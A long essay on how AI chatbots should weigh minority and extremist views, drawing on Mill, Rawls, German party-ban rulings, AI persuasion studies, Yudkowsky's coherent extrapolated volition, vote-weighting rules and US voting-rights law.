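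Mill's first reason, that a silenced view may be true, is stronger when one system answers millions of people. Suppose each of 20 newspapers has a one in two chance of leaving out a correct but unpopular view. If the editors decide independently, the chance that all 20 leave it out is about one in a million. If everyone relies on one chatbot with the same chance of leaving it out, the chance that everyone misses it is still one in two. Real newspapers copy one another and chatbot users read other things, so the true difference is smaller, but a single system does make it more likely that people all miss the same view. The argument also applies when no government is involved, because Mill feared the pressure of prevailing opinion as well as the law.

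Leaving a view out of a chatbot's standard answer doesn't silence it, though, if users can still ask about it. And no answer could include every lone dissenter's opinion. Mill's argument therefore supports a weaker requirement than mentioning every view. A model shouldn't refuse to explain a view merely because few people hold it, and a confident answer should include the best objection to its conclusion. On a question of fact, the model should also state how well the objection holds up against the evidence, to avoid false balance.

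Mill also suggested which side to favor when there isn't room for every view. On the great open questions of politics, he thought the side in the minority at the time deserved more encouragement, because it was likely to represent interests that everybody else was neglecting. This reasoning applies well to the wheelchair user's objection but poorly to the extremists, who want to promote their interest at the expense of people who are already a minority.

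### When voicing a view does harm

Mill limited his defence of liberty with what is now called the harm principle, which allows society to compel a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill writes in *On Liberty* that once someone's conduct damages other people's interests, "society has jurisdiction over it", but people must still ask whether interfering would do more good than leaving it alone.

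Mill applied this to speech with the example of corn dealers, the grain merchants whom poor people blamed for the price of bread. He argued that a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone may deserve punishment for shouting it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house or handing it round the mob on a placard. The Spectator's *The tweet police* stresses how narrow this exception is. Mill did not suggest punishing people for falsely accusing the dealers of profiteering or for stirring up hatred against them. He also did not mention how many people believed the accusation.

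In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that the claim that corn dealers starve the poor should be left alone when printed in a newspaper, but may be punished when delivered to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A chatbot's answer is usually closer to the newspaper case because it goes to one person in private. But the chatbot can't observe the user's surroundings. The only sign of a mob may be the user's mention of a target, a time or a weapon, and by then the same claim is more dangerous. An AI agent with access to thousands of social media accounts could also assemble the mob itself. A developer could reasonably let a model explain an accusation in an answer but forbid it to post the accusation at scale.

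People can dislike a view without being harmed by it. Stray and colleagues compared answers that gave each side a paragraph with answers that took only the reader's side. Conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answers on abortion, and liberals' was 14 per cent lower for those on cutting police budgets. The researchers attribute these drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". If such annoyance counted as harm, a majority could exclude any minority view that annoyed it enough.

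### Reasonable and unreasonable doctrines

The corn-dealer test covers only immediate danger, but a doctrine can also do harm slowly, by winning converts until its supporters have the power to act on it. The American philosopher John Rawls addressed this problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993) by distinguishing reasonable doctrines from unreasonable ones.

For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to live with others on fair terms that those others could accept as free and equal citizens. They also accept that sincere, intelligent people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, so they don't use the state to impose their whole outlook on others. Sorensen and colleagues define "reasonable" very differently, and under their definition a view can qualify because enough people share it. In Rawls's sense, whether a doctrine is reasonable doesn't depend on how popular or strange it is,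 or on whether it is false.

Rawls's test distinguishes the sect from the extremists regardless of their size. The sect is reasonable as long as it leaves outsiders alone, even if its beliefs about medicine are wrong. The extremists would be unreasonable even with ten million supporters, because their policy denies disabled people equal standing as citizens. The religious believer who wants the law to forbid euthanasia for everyone is a harder case. Rawls thought laws on such basic matters needed reasons that people of other faiths could also accept. The believer can offer one, such as protecting patients from pressure, so wanting a ban doesn't by itself make him unreasonable.

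Rawls compared doctrines that reject democratic freedoms to war and disease, and wrote that a just society had the practical task of containing them, but he said little about how. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong developed the idea in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004), describing containment as policy meant to stop such doctrines from spreading and arguing that it need not violate anybody's rights. On his account, rights protect people's pursuit of their own ends within a system of fair cooperation. People with unreasonable views keep the ordinary rights of citizens, but these do not include a right to work towards stripping others of theirs.

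An AI developer who followed Quong would withhold help only with promoting unreasonable doctrines. Someone who wants the state to kill disabled people could still get full help with a tax return or a sick child. But somebody has to decide which doctrines are unreasonable, and most governments and companies are tempted to label their strongest critics that way.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued against Rawls that calling an opponent unreasonable disguises a political decision as a finding of reason. She thought that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that democracy works by turning enemies into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to fight. In her view, a conflict that is excluded from accepted debate comes back in a more violent form. Stray and colleagues cite Mouffe when they warn that excluded factions are likely to attack democracy.

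That is a prediction about behaviour, and they offer no evidence for it. It also concerns people who can't take part in politics, whereas a group missing from a chatbot's answer can still vote, publish and march. Mouffe held that a democracy can't treat people who reject its basic institutions as legitimate adversaries, though it should admit that excluding them is a political choice. Her disagreement with Quong about the extremists is therefore smaller than it looks. AI developers should publish the positions they won't promote, with their reasons, so that critics can dispute them.

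### A party too weak to ban

German judges have had to decide whether a group's size counts for or against it when its aims are hostile to democracy. The constitution lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the democratic order. In the headnotes to its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), the court called a ban "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" that a democracy has against an organised enemy.

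The case concerned the NPD, a far-right party that wanted an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), reports that the judges found the party was working systematically towards aims incompatible with human dignity and democracy. They still unanimously refused to ban it, because it was too weak. It had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament. In more than fifty years it had never established itself in a state parliament, and other parties wouldn't work with it.

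In its 2017 ruling on the NPD, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that banning a party requires specific and weighty signs that it might succeed, a condition the court called potentiality. This changed the standard from 1956, when the court banned the Communist Party and held that even a party with no foreseeable prospect of success could be unconstitutional. The 2017 ruling added that a ban is not a means of prohibiting views or an ideology, and that policing and criminal law were the right response to intimidation by NPD members.

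The ruling separates the danger that a group will take over the state from the danger that its members will attack their neighbours. The first grows with the group's size because a takeover requires many supporters, but one person can carry out an attack. A small group is therefore less of a threat to democracy but can be just as much of a threat to the people it hates, so a developer can't assume an extremist view is harmless just because few people hold it.

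German legislators then amended the constitution so that the court could exclude such parties from state funding. In January 2024 the court excluded the same party, now called Die Heimat, for six years. The party had won 0.1 per cent of the vote in the 2021 federal election and reported 3,199 members at the end of 2020. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), the party's chance of success was irrelevant this time. The court needed only to find that the party was acting in a planned way to undermine or abolish the democratic order.

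Die Heimat's poor election results had already disqualified it from public funding, which German parties receive only if they win at least 0.5 per cent of the vote in a federal or European election, or 1 per cent in a state election. So the law has a size test for all parties and a separate test of their aims that applies regardless of size.

A developer's refusal to let its model write propaganda for an extremist group is much closer to the 2024 decision than to a ban. The group can still write its own leaflets, so the developer needs less justification than a state that wants to dissolve a party, and the group's chances of success don't matter.

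#### When the group is large

Stray and colleagues would include even a dangerous view once enough people hold it, except in cases like incitement to violence. Under the 2017 ruling, by contrast, a larger following would have counted against the NPD by making it easier to ban.

Germans now face this conflict over the AfD, a party with millions of voters. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), an AFP report from 2 December, describes the party as partly far-right and says that several Social Democratic state interior ministers want to examine a ban. Ulrich Siegmund could become the first AfD politician to head a state government. The Federal Constitutional Court has banned only two parties in 75 years, both in the 1950s. In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 per cent opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

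If the court heard such a case, it would be hard to argue that the AfD is too small to achieve its aims. The judges would still have to decide whether those aims are hostile to democracy and whether the party is acting on them. The AfD's size also means that a chatbot should include it in an answer on German politics, because an answer without it would be of little use to the party's supporters or opponents.

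The two positions are compatible if the purpose of inclusion is to inform readers. Readers need to know about a large extremist movement because it may affect their lives, so its size is a reason to describe it but not to help it grow. Developers also should not assume that everyone who votes for a party shares the most extreme opinion in it. The share of people who accept a particular extreme statement will usually be much lower than the party's share of the vote.

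### Describing, explaining, arguing for and assisting

There is no single answer to how large a group must hold an extremist position before an output reflects it, because a model can do at least four things with a position: describe it, explain why people hold it, argue for it, or help somebody act on it.

| What the model does | Does the group's size matter? | What should rule it out |
|---|---|---|
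| Describe | Yes, in general answers | Irrelevance to the question |
| Explain | Hardly | Detail that would mainly help someone cause harm |
| Argue for | No | An unreasonable aim, or signs of a target |
| Assist | No | The harm the act would do |

Describing an extremist view means stating that some people hold it. A general answer on whether euthanasia should be legal need not mention a tiny group's demand that the state kill disabled people. If the group were large, a few words would be enough. For a question about history, the share of people who hold the view today doesn't matter. The Nazi government murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in its "euthanasia" killing centres in 1940 and 1941. An answer about the history of euthanasia in Germany should describe the doctrine behind these killings even if nobody alive believes it.

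Explaining an extremist position means setting out its supporters' reasons and where those ideas came from. Historians, teachers and moderators need this, and so do disabled people who want to know what their opponents think. Mill believed that people should hear opposing arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form", from people who believe them. A model that gives only a weak version leaves readers unprepared for the real argument. Models should therefore explain such positions readily, however small the group that holds them.

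Arguing for a view means trying to make the reader accept it. Explaining the view can differ from this by as little as the words "supporters claim that", which a user can easily delete. This weakens the distinction, but it still affects most readers, who see the attribution and any replies to the argument. OpenAI's 2025 Spec let users request one-sided arguments, such as its case for Stalin. A developer could allow that for study or debate practice and still stop the model from volunteering such arguments or tailoring them to a person who seems to be wavering.

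Assisting extremists is the easiest to judge because the harm depends on the act. Helping them compile a list of disabled people's addresses would be equally wrong whether one person or ten million asked. Recruitment material falls between arguing and assisting because it consists of words but is meant to give a group more people to act with.

### How far AI conversations move opinions

These distinctions matter largely because chatbots can change people's minds, as experiments over the past two years have shown. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These are relative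 gains, so a 51 per cent improvement would turn a shift of 8 points into one of about 12.

The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made. The models persuaded largely by supplying a lot of information quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. This counts against letting a model argue for an extremist position as persuasively as it can, because the reader would get less accurate information.

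*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pools 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changed political attitudes more than human experts did. The researchers also tested the models against professional political canvassers. An extremist group's size now limits its reach less than it used to, because a group with a few hundred members could afford a chatbot but never a team of skilled canvassers.

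Conversations with AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who discussed a petition with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The petitions were real and covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament.

The conversations that changed attitudes most differed from those that changed behaviour most. People's attitudes changed more when they learned more, but learning had little connection with whether they signed. Mill made a similar distinction in his corn-dealer example, between spreading an opinion and urging a crowd to act on it. His example suggests that a developer should be stricter about calls to action than about informative explanations, even though explanations can change minds.

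A model may also shift opinions without being instructed to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found such shifts in voice conversations, and they were larger among people who initially disagreed with the model. Careful wording alone can't make a conversation about an extremist view neutral. But these conversations lasted several turns, so the study doesn't show that a single sentence in a list of views shifts opinions.

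*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on whether models could persuade people of extremist views as easily as they persuade them about ordinary policy. In a survey experiment with 6,157 people, the ranking of models by persuasiveness was broadly similar for immigration and the minimum wage, so the skill seems to carry over from one policy to another. But most people would probably resist the idea of killing disabled people much more strongly than a change to the minimum wage.

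Even a very small effect would matter at large scale. If an answer converted one reader in a thousand, it would create 100,000 new supporters among 100 million readers. A group just below an inclusion threshold could pass it because of the chatbot's own answers, and the next survey would seem to justify including it.

Stray and colleagues point out that a model that never changed anybody's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to alter the user's opinion. If one side has better arguments, they write, those arguments should persuade. The best arguments against killing disabled people are very good, so a reader who gets a full explanation of the extremist position, with replies, should usually come away less sympathetic to it. Researchers could test this by comparing a bare description, an explanation with replies and a request for support, but the experiments above don't include that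 comparison.

### When only one action is possible

An AI can include a view in an answer and still reject it, but it usually can't do both when it acts. If an AI agent orders pork for a hundred people, the four who don't eat it go hungry, even if the agent described their objection fairly beforehand. For actions, the important number is therefore how many objectors should be enough to stop one.

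In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this humanity's extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

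People's volitions will conflict, so Yudkowsky's AI would act only where they cohere. Coherence rises as more people agree and feel more strongly, and falls as more people disagree. Confused or self-contradictory wishes, which he called muddled, count for less. He was explicit that this is not majority voting, since a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

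Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The AI should be slow to say yes and should "listen carefully for 'no'". Preventing one narrow outcome needs much less agreement than steering everyone into one, because it leaves nearly every other outcome possible. Suppose there were an 80 per cent chance that our far wiser descendants would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

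#### How few dissenters can block

Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a simple one shows what his rule implies. Suppose everyone either supports an action or objects to it, and each objection counts w times as much as each supporter's wish. A share d of the population can then block the action if

w × d ≥ 1 − d, or d ≥ 1/(1 + w).

| How much each objection counts (w) | Smallest share that can block |
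|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 14.3% |
| 24 | 4% |
| 99 | 1% |

The four diners can stop the pork order if each of their objections counts at least 24 times as much as each of the other 96 people's preference for pork. That weight seems easy to justify if the 96 would be nearly as happy with chicken and the four would otherwise eat nothing, but it would be absurd if the four merely preferred chicken. A fixed percentage threshold would give the same result in both cases, because four out of 100 people object in each.

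The share of people needed to block an option should also depend on what options would remain. Ruling out pork leaves the rest of the menu, but if every group of four diners could veto a different dish, 25 groups could rule out everything at a restaurant that serves 20 dishes. If that happens, an agent should ask the diners if it can safely wait, and otherwise choose the dish with the weakest objections.

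#### The trouble with easy vetoes

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days and recorded the change in the essay. A rule that makes blocking easy also makes it hard to correct the programmers' original mistakes, since a minority can block the correction too. He therefore moved his rules on coherence out of the system's starting design and treated them as possible features of the world it might later create. The problem also arises on a small scale, so a developer who favours objectors has to decide first what counts as doing nothing. If an agent has always ordered pork and treats any change as the action that needs consent, the majority of 96 can veto a switch to chicken.

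The proposal also did not guarantee protection for minorities. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80 per cent of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to include a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone, and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested a Last Judge as a possible safeguard, one person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. That person could stop everything, but the power would come from holding the office, not from being a dissenter.

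In theory, extrapolation could deal with extremists. If they want disabled people dead because of false beliefs or a hatred they would rather not feel, their extrapolated volition wouldn't include the killing. But nobody can calculate this today, and a developer who claimed to know what people would want if they were wiser could dismiss any dissenter. Yudkowsky warned against making such claims in disputes between humans, where if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

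Present-day agents need a cruder rule, and they can use Dworkin's distinction between wishes about one's own life and wishes about other people's lives. The four diners object to what they would have to eat. If four other guests said they would walk out unless the agent cancelled the wheelchair user's meal, their objection might be just as strong and clear, and the formula would then give it the same weight. The agent should still order her dinner, because they are objecting to what happens to her rather than to them.

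## How much weight a group gets, and when vulnerable groups should get more

A developer that has decided which views to include must still decide how much of the answer each one gets. The common proposals fit a single formula. If a group has a share s of the population, its weight w follows

w ∝ s^a,

where the developer chooses the exponent a. When a is 1, weight is proportional to group share. When a is 0, every included view gets the same weight. A rule named after the British geneticist Lionel Penrose sets a at 0.5, so that weight depends on the square root of group share. If people split 90 to 10, one square root is three times the other, and the answer divides 75 to 25.

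| Exponent | Weights when people split 90/10 | Weights when people split 99/1 | Smallest group due 15 words out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (proportional) | 90/10 | 99/1 | 7.5% |
| a = 0.5 (square root) | 75/25 | 91/9 | 0.65% |
| a = 0 (equal) | 50/50 | 50/50 | any size |

The last column assumes that there are two views and that stating one recognisably takes at least 15 words. In a short answer, the choice of exponent therefore also determines how large a group must be for its view to be included.

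The exponent a can also be far above 1. On a question with two answers, RLHF with a β of 0.1 changes how often each answer appears in the same way as setting a to 10.

### Proportional weight

Kim and colleagues treat proportionality as an axiom for training. They point out that if a system always gives the majority's answer, a shift in opinion from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent can reverse every output, whereas proportional outputs would hardly change. Exact proportionality also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, because its favourite answer can never make up more than the group's true share of outputs.

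Another advantage of proportional weight is that it doesn't depend on how software divides people into groups. Suppose a 10 per cent group splits into two halves that word their view differently. With proportional weight, the halves still get 10 per cent between them. If weight is based on the square root of group size, their combined share rises from 25 to 32 per cent, and if every group gets equal weight, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Campaigners could exploit either of these last two rules by presenting one opinion as several.

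The US Electoral College, which chooses the president, guarantees each state two votes and adds more according to its population. Wyoming has about 0.2 per cent of the population and 0.6 per cent of the votes, while California has 11.9 per cent of the population and 10.2 per cent of the votes. A developer could likewise give every included view one sentence and divide the remaining space in proportion to each group's size. If that sentence takes 15 words, a 1 per cent group would get about 17 words of a 200-word answer with two views.

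### Why Penrose's rule does not fit opinion groups

Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946 for assemblies in which countries of different sizes vote through delegates. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) sets out the mathematics. Penrose assumed that citizens vote as if each tossed a fair coin. In a country of a million voters, the winning side then leads by about 800 votes on average, and in a country of 100 million it leads by about 8,000. The larger country has 100 times as many voters, but its delegate represents a net majority only ten times as large and so should have only ten times the weight.

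*Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) recommended weighting each national government's vote in the EU's Council by the square root of its country's population, so that citizens of every member state would have the same influence. The Council's votes under the Treaty of Nice were already close to this. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) calculated that they were roughly proportional to population raised to the power of 0.48, where a square root is a power of 0.5. Germany had 15.9 per cent of the EU's population and 8.2 per cent of the votes, while Malta had 0.1 per cent of the population and 0.9 per cent of the votes.

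Penrose's square-root rule depends heavily on the assumption that people vote independently, as if tossing coins. If everyone in a country agrees, its delegate speaks for the whole population, and weight should be proportional to population. Grimmett shows that even a shared bias among voters can make the average margin grow in proportion to population. Kurz and colleagues found the same pattern for decisions with a range of options, such as tax rates. Square-root weights are fair when people's opinions are independent, but proportional weights are fair when opinion divides sharply along constituency lines. People who share a view on euthanasia agree about it by definition, so Penrose's reasoning supports giving them proportional weight.

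A better argument for square-root weights in AI answers is based on the value of each extra word. Readers learn more from the first sentence about a view than from the tenth. If the value of another word to a view's holders is inversely proportional to the number of words the view already has, dividing the space by group share produces the most total value. If it is inversely proportional to the square of that number, square-root weights do best. If the value falls faster still, the best division is closer to equal. Researchers could estimate how quickly the value falls by asking people how well answers of different lengths represent them.

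### Equal weight and equal approval

Larry Sanger's proposal that Wikipedia give competing views roughly equal space sets *a* close to 0. Stray and colleagues want to equalise approval instead, which may or may not require equal space. From all possible answers, they discard any that could be replaced by one with more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Stray and colleagues define the politically neutral answer, the one with maximum equal approval, as the answer on this frontier that the two sides approve of most equally.

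To test the idea, they chose 20 contested issues in US policy and adapted ten Reddit posts on each into prompts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Five models gave their default answers to all 200 prompts. One of them, GPT-5.4, also answered each prompt three more times, once for each side and once with a balanced answer made up of a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. There were 1,600 answers in total.

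Each of the 7,434 US participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer about each issue. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means the participant "agrees" that they approve of the answer.

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
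|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Conservative side only (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal side only (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Approval of the balanced answers differed between the sides by less than 5 per cent on average. Participants' approval of these answers was, on average, less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of answers that took only their own side, although the drop was much larger on abortion. When participants judged whether an answer was fair, the drop was 2 per cent or less. Equal approval isn't enough on its own. The two sides liked Grok's default answers almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers.

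The study is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can accept the same account of it. The approval was mild, since 0.68 falls between neutral and "agree". Participants rated single answers, so the results don't show whether people would keep using a balanced chatbot if a partisan one were available.

The study provides little evidence about groups of 1 or 2 per cent, because the researchers divided people into two large sides on every issue. Each kind of answer got roughly 190 ratings per issue, so a view held by 1 per cent of people would account for about two of them. The researchers suggest justified representation as a way to choose more than two sides, but they haven't tested it.

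Equal approval could also give a tiny group too much influence. Suppose 99 per cent of people rate one answer at 0.80 and the other 1 per cent rate it at 0.20. A second answer gets 0.35 from the majority and 0.30 from the minority. If these were the only two answers, the criterion would select the second, lowering the majority's rating by 0.45 to raise the minority's by 0.10. It would also give more influence to groups that are harder to please. Stray and colleagues note that a developer could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size.

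### Power in proportion to stakes

None of these exponents reflects what a group stands to lose. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They measure stakes by how much the decision affects a person's flourishing, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone a stake. On this view, equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. The principle also gives each person control of her own body, because nobody else has a comparable stake in it.

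Suppose a euthanasia law would reassure 95 people in 100 about their own deaths but expose the other five, who are disabled, to pressure to die. On an invented scale of wellbeing, each of the 95 would go from 100 to 102, and each of the five from 16 to 4. The 95 would gain 190 points in total, and the five would lose 60.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also allow priority for people who are badly off. They apply a function such as the square root to wellbeing, so that each point counts for more when a person has few. With the square root, a fall from 16 to 4 counts as a loss of 2, and a rise from 100 to 102 counts as a gain of only about 0.1.

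| How the weights are set | Weight of the 5 disabled people | Weight of the other 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5% | 95% |
| Stakes | 24% | 76% |
| Stakes, with priority for the badly off | 51% | 49% |

If vulnerable people's votes get extra weight, five people could outvote 95. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes according to their interests, such weights always select the option with the highest total of adjusted wellbeing. The weights also prevent cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

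But the result depends on estimates that people will dispute. If each disabled person fell only from 16 to 13, the group's weight would be 7 per cent by stakes and 17 per cent with priority. Anyone who doubts that legal euthanasia leads to pressure will reject the larger estimated loss, so a developer must judge one of the main claims in the debate to set the weights.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) accept weighting votes by stakes but reject giving extra weight to people who are badly off. They argue that people disagree about what justice requires, and that a voting rule based on one theory of justice prevents them from deciding this for themselves. Badly off people may also use their extra votes to support policies that make them worse off. Their third objection, that someone can be badly off but hardly affected by a decision, is weak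 against Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, which gives such a person little weight.

A larger problem for AI developers is that Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to allocate formal power, such as votes, according to people's stakes, and an answer isn't a vote. They don't want to ration the influence that comes from giving good reasons. They say that weighted votes could be combined with the philosopher Thomas Christiano's proposal to give every option an equal voice in debate. Stakes are therefore a better guide to what an AI agent should do than to how many words an answer should give each view. High stakes are a good reason for an answer to mention a risk that readers might otherwise miss, and one clear sentence may be enough.

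### Protecting whoever is worst off

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Rawls applied it to society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He thought they would choose principles that made the worst-off members as well off as possible. Someone who didn't know whether she would be disabled would probably want a general answer on euthanasia to mention the risk of pressure. The warning would take only a few seconds to read, and it could matter a great deal to her if she turned out to be disabled.

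Stray and colleagues point out that maximising equal approval also maximises the lowest approval. But the people who like an answer least may not be badly off in any other way. If billionaires disliked every answer on wealth taxes, a rule that maximised the lowest approval would favour them. So would MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a chatbot to please its least satisfied group. A developer who wants to protect vulnerable people has to measure something other than satisfaction with the answer.

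### MacKinnon's case against neutrality

In *Weaponizing the First Amendment*, the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon (2020) argues that equal treatment of viewpoints protects whoever already has power. Early in the twentieth century, the US Supreme Court justices who defended free speech usually wrote in dissent, defending socialists, pacifists and other critics of the state. They stressed how weak these speakers were. From the 1970s, courts built free speech law around neutrality between viewpoints instead.

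MacKinnon calls this formal equality, meaning the law treats everyone alike regardless of who dominates whom. Courts have since used it to protect Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, and pornographers whom a local law would have made liable for harm to women. In her view, such speech also silences the people it targets, so a court that refuses to take sides leaves the existing hierarchy in place. On this reasoning, an AI answer that gives one paragraph to a persecuted group and one to its persecutors isn't neutral.

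Stray and colleagues reply that her criticism seldom applies to maximum equal approval, for three reasons:

- Less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a minority more than its proportional share.
- Favouring one side could drive the other away, when the aim is for everyone to trust the same source.
- People often disagree about which side has more power.

The first reason applies to disabled people but not to women, who are about half the population, or to black South Africans under apartheid, who were a large majority. It also favours small, powerful groups. The second reason is stronger, because a sentence about a vulnerable group does no good if the people who most need to read it have switched to a partisan chatbot.

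MacKinnon's own account supports the third reason, since she writes that dominant groups have successfully presented themselves as powerless dissenters. That makes equal treatment a sensible default, but it doesn't justify ignoring good evidence about who bears a risk. The researchers accept that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight.

### Exempting or reserving seats for small minorities

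Several countries give small minorities easier access to parliament. Germany's 1953 election law already exempted national minorities' party lists from the 5 per cent threshold. The SSW, which the Bundestag describes as the party of the Danish and Frisian minority, won a seat this way in 2025. The Federal Returning Officer's *Bundestagswahl 2025, Heft 2* (2025) shows how few votes it needed. In the provisional count, officials divided each party's votes by 68,100 and rounded to the nearest whole number, so the SSW's 76,126 votes (1.117) gave it one seat.

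About 34,000 votes would have been enough for the SSW to enter the Bundestag, compared with almost 2.5 million for a party subject to the threshold. But the exemption gives the SSW no extra weight. Its one seat out of 630 is about 0.16 per cent of the Bundestag, close to its share of the vote.

Slovenia reserves one of the 90 seats in its National Assembly for the Italian minority and one for the Hungarian minority. The 2002 census counted 2,258 Italians, about 0.1 per cent of the population, so their one seat is roughly ten times their proportional share. Members of each minority elect their own deputy and also vote in the general election. A law that concerns only these minorities' rights cannot pass without their deputies' consent.

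Romania gives one seat in its lower house to each recognised national minority whose organisation misses the ordinary threshold but wins at least about 5 per cent of the average number of votes per deputy. Nearly twenty minorities have gained seats this way in recent elections.

Germany's approach is the best model for a general AI answer. A developer can drop the size requirement for a group with a great deal at stake, and have the AI give the group's concern a sentence and say how many people share it. This avoids false balance because the concern doesn't take up half the answer. Slovenia's veto suits an AI agent better, for example when it is about to change a service that only one small group uses.

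### US size tests and *Louisiana v. Callais*

American voting-rights law has protected minorities while also requiring them to be large. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting practices that leave members of a racial or language minority with less opportunity than others to elect the representatives they want. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the US Supreme Court set three conditions for people who challenge a map of electoral districts under this section:

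- The minority must be large and geographically compact enough to be a majority in one district.
- It must be politically cohesive.
- The white majority must vote as a bloc that usually defeats the minority's preferred candidate.

In *Bartlett v. Strickland* (2009), the court confirmed that a majority means more than half of a district's voting-age population. North Carolina had drawn a district where Black voters made up about 39 per cent of that population and could elect their preferred candidate with some white support, but the court held that Section 2 did not require such districts. In a state with six districts, half of one district is about 8 per cent of the state's population. A group of that size could meet the test if its members lived close together, even though a much larger but scattered group could fail it.

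The conditions on size and cohesion resemble justified representation, but the condition on bloc voting, which limits help to minorities that usually lose, has no counterpart there. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that people in a persistent minority don't have political equality under majority rule, because greater numbers are themselves a source of power. An AI developer could apply this idea by checking whether the same group's view is missing from answers on many subjects. Leaving a group out of one answer may be reasonable, but a group that is always left out has a stronger claim to be included when an answer has room for another view.

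The protection is now much weaker. The American Constitution Society's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) reports that Black residents made up about a third of Louisiana's population after the 2020 census, but the legislature drew only one majority-Black district out of six. It added a second after voters sued. On 29 April 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the second district was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

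Under the new standard described in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), challengers need evidence that supports a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. They must produce an alternative map, drawn without using race as a criterion, that adds a majority-minority district and meets the state's political goals, which may include helping one party. They must also show that party loyalty does not explain why the races vote differently.

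Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive is "nearly impossible", and that a state can defend itself simply by announcing a partisan gerrymander. By mid-May, some state legislatures had eliminated majority-minority districts or were considering it. In Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang*, a critic of the ruling notes that Congress had amended Section 2 in 1982 to cover discriminatory results as well as intentions.

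A test that counts only intentional omissions would protect almost nobody, because a training setting such as β can nearly remove a group's answer from an AI system's output without anyone intending it. Developers therefore need to check what their systems leave out.

### Who decides that a group is vulnerable

Someone has to identify vulnerable groups before they can get extra help. Germany recognises four national minorities: Danes, Frisians, Sorbs, and the Sinti and Roma. People with Turkish roots are far more numerous but don't qualify. According to a legal note from the Bundestag's research service, the exemption covers a party of one particular minority, but not a party that aims to represent several. Slovenia reserves no parliamentary seat for its Roma, although the 2002 census counted more Roma than Italians.

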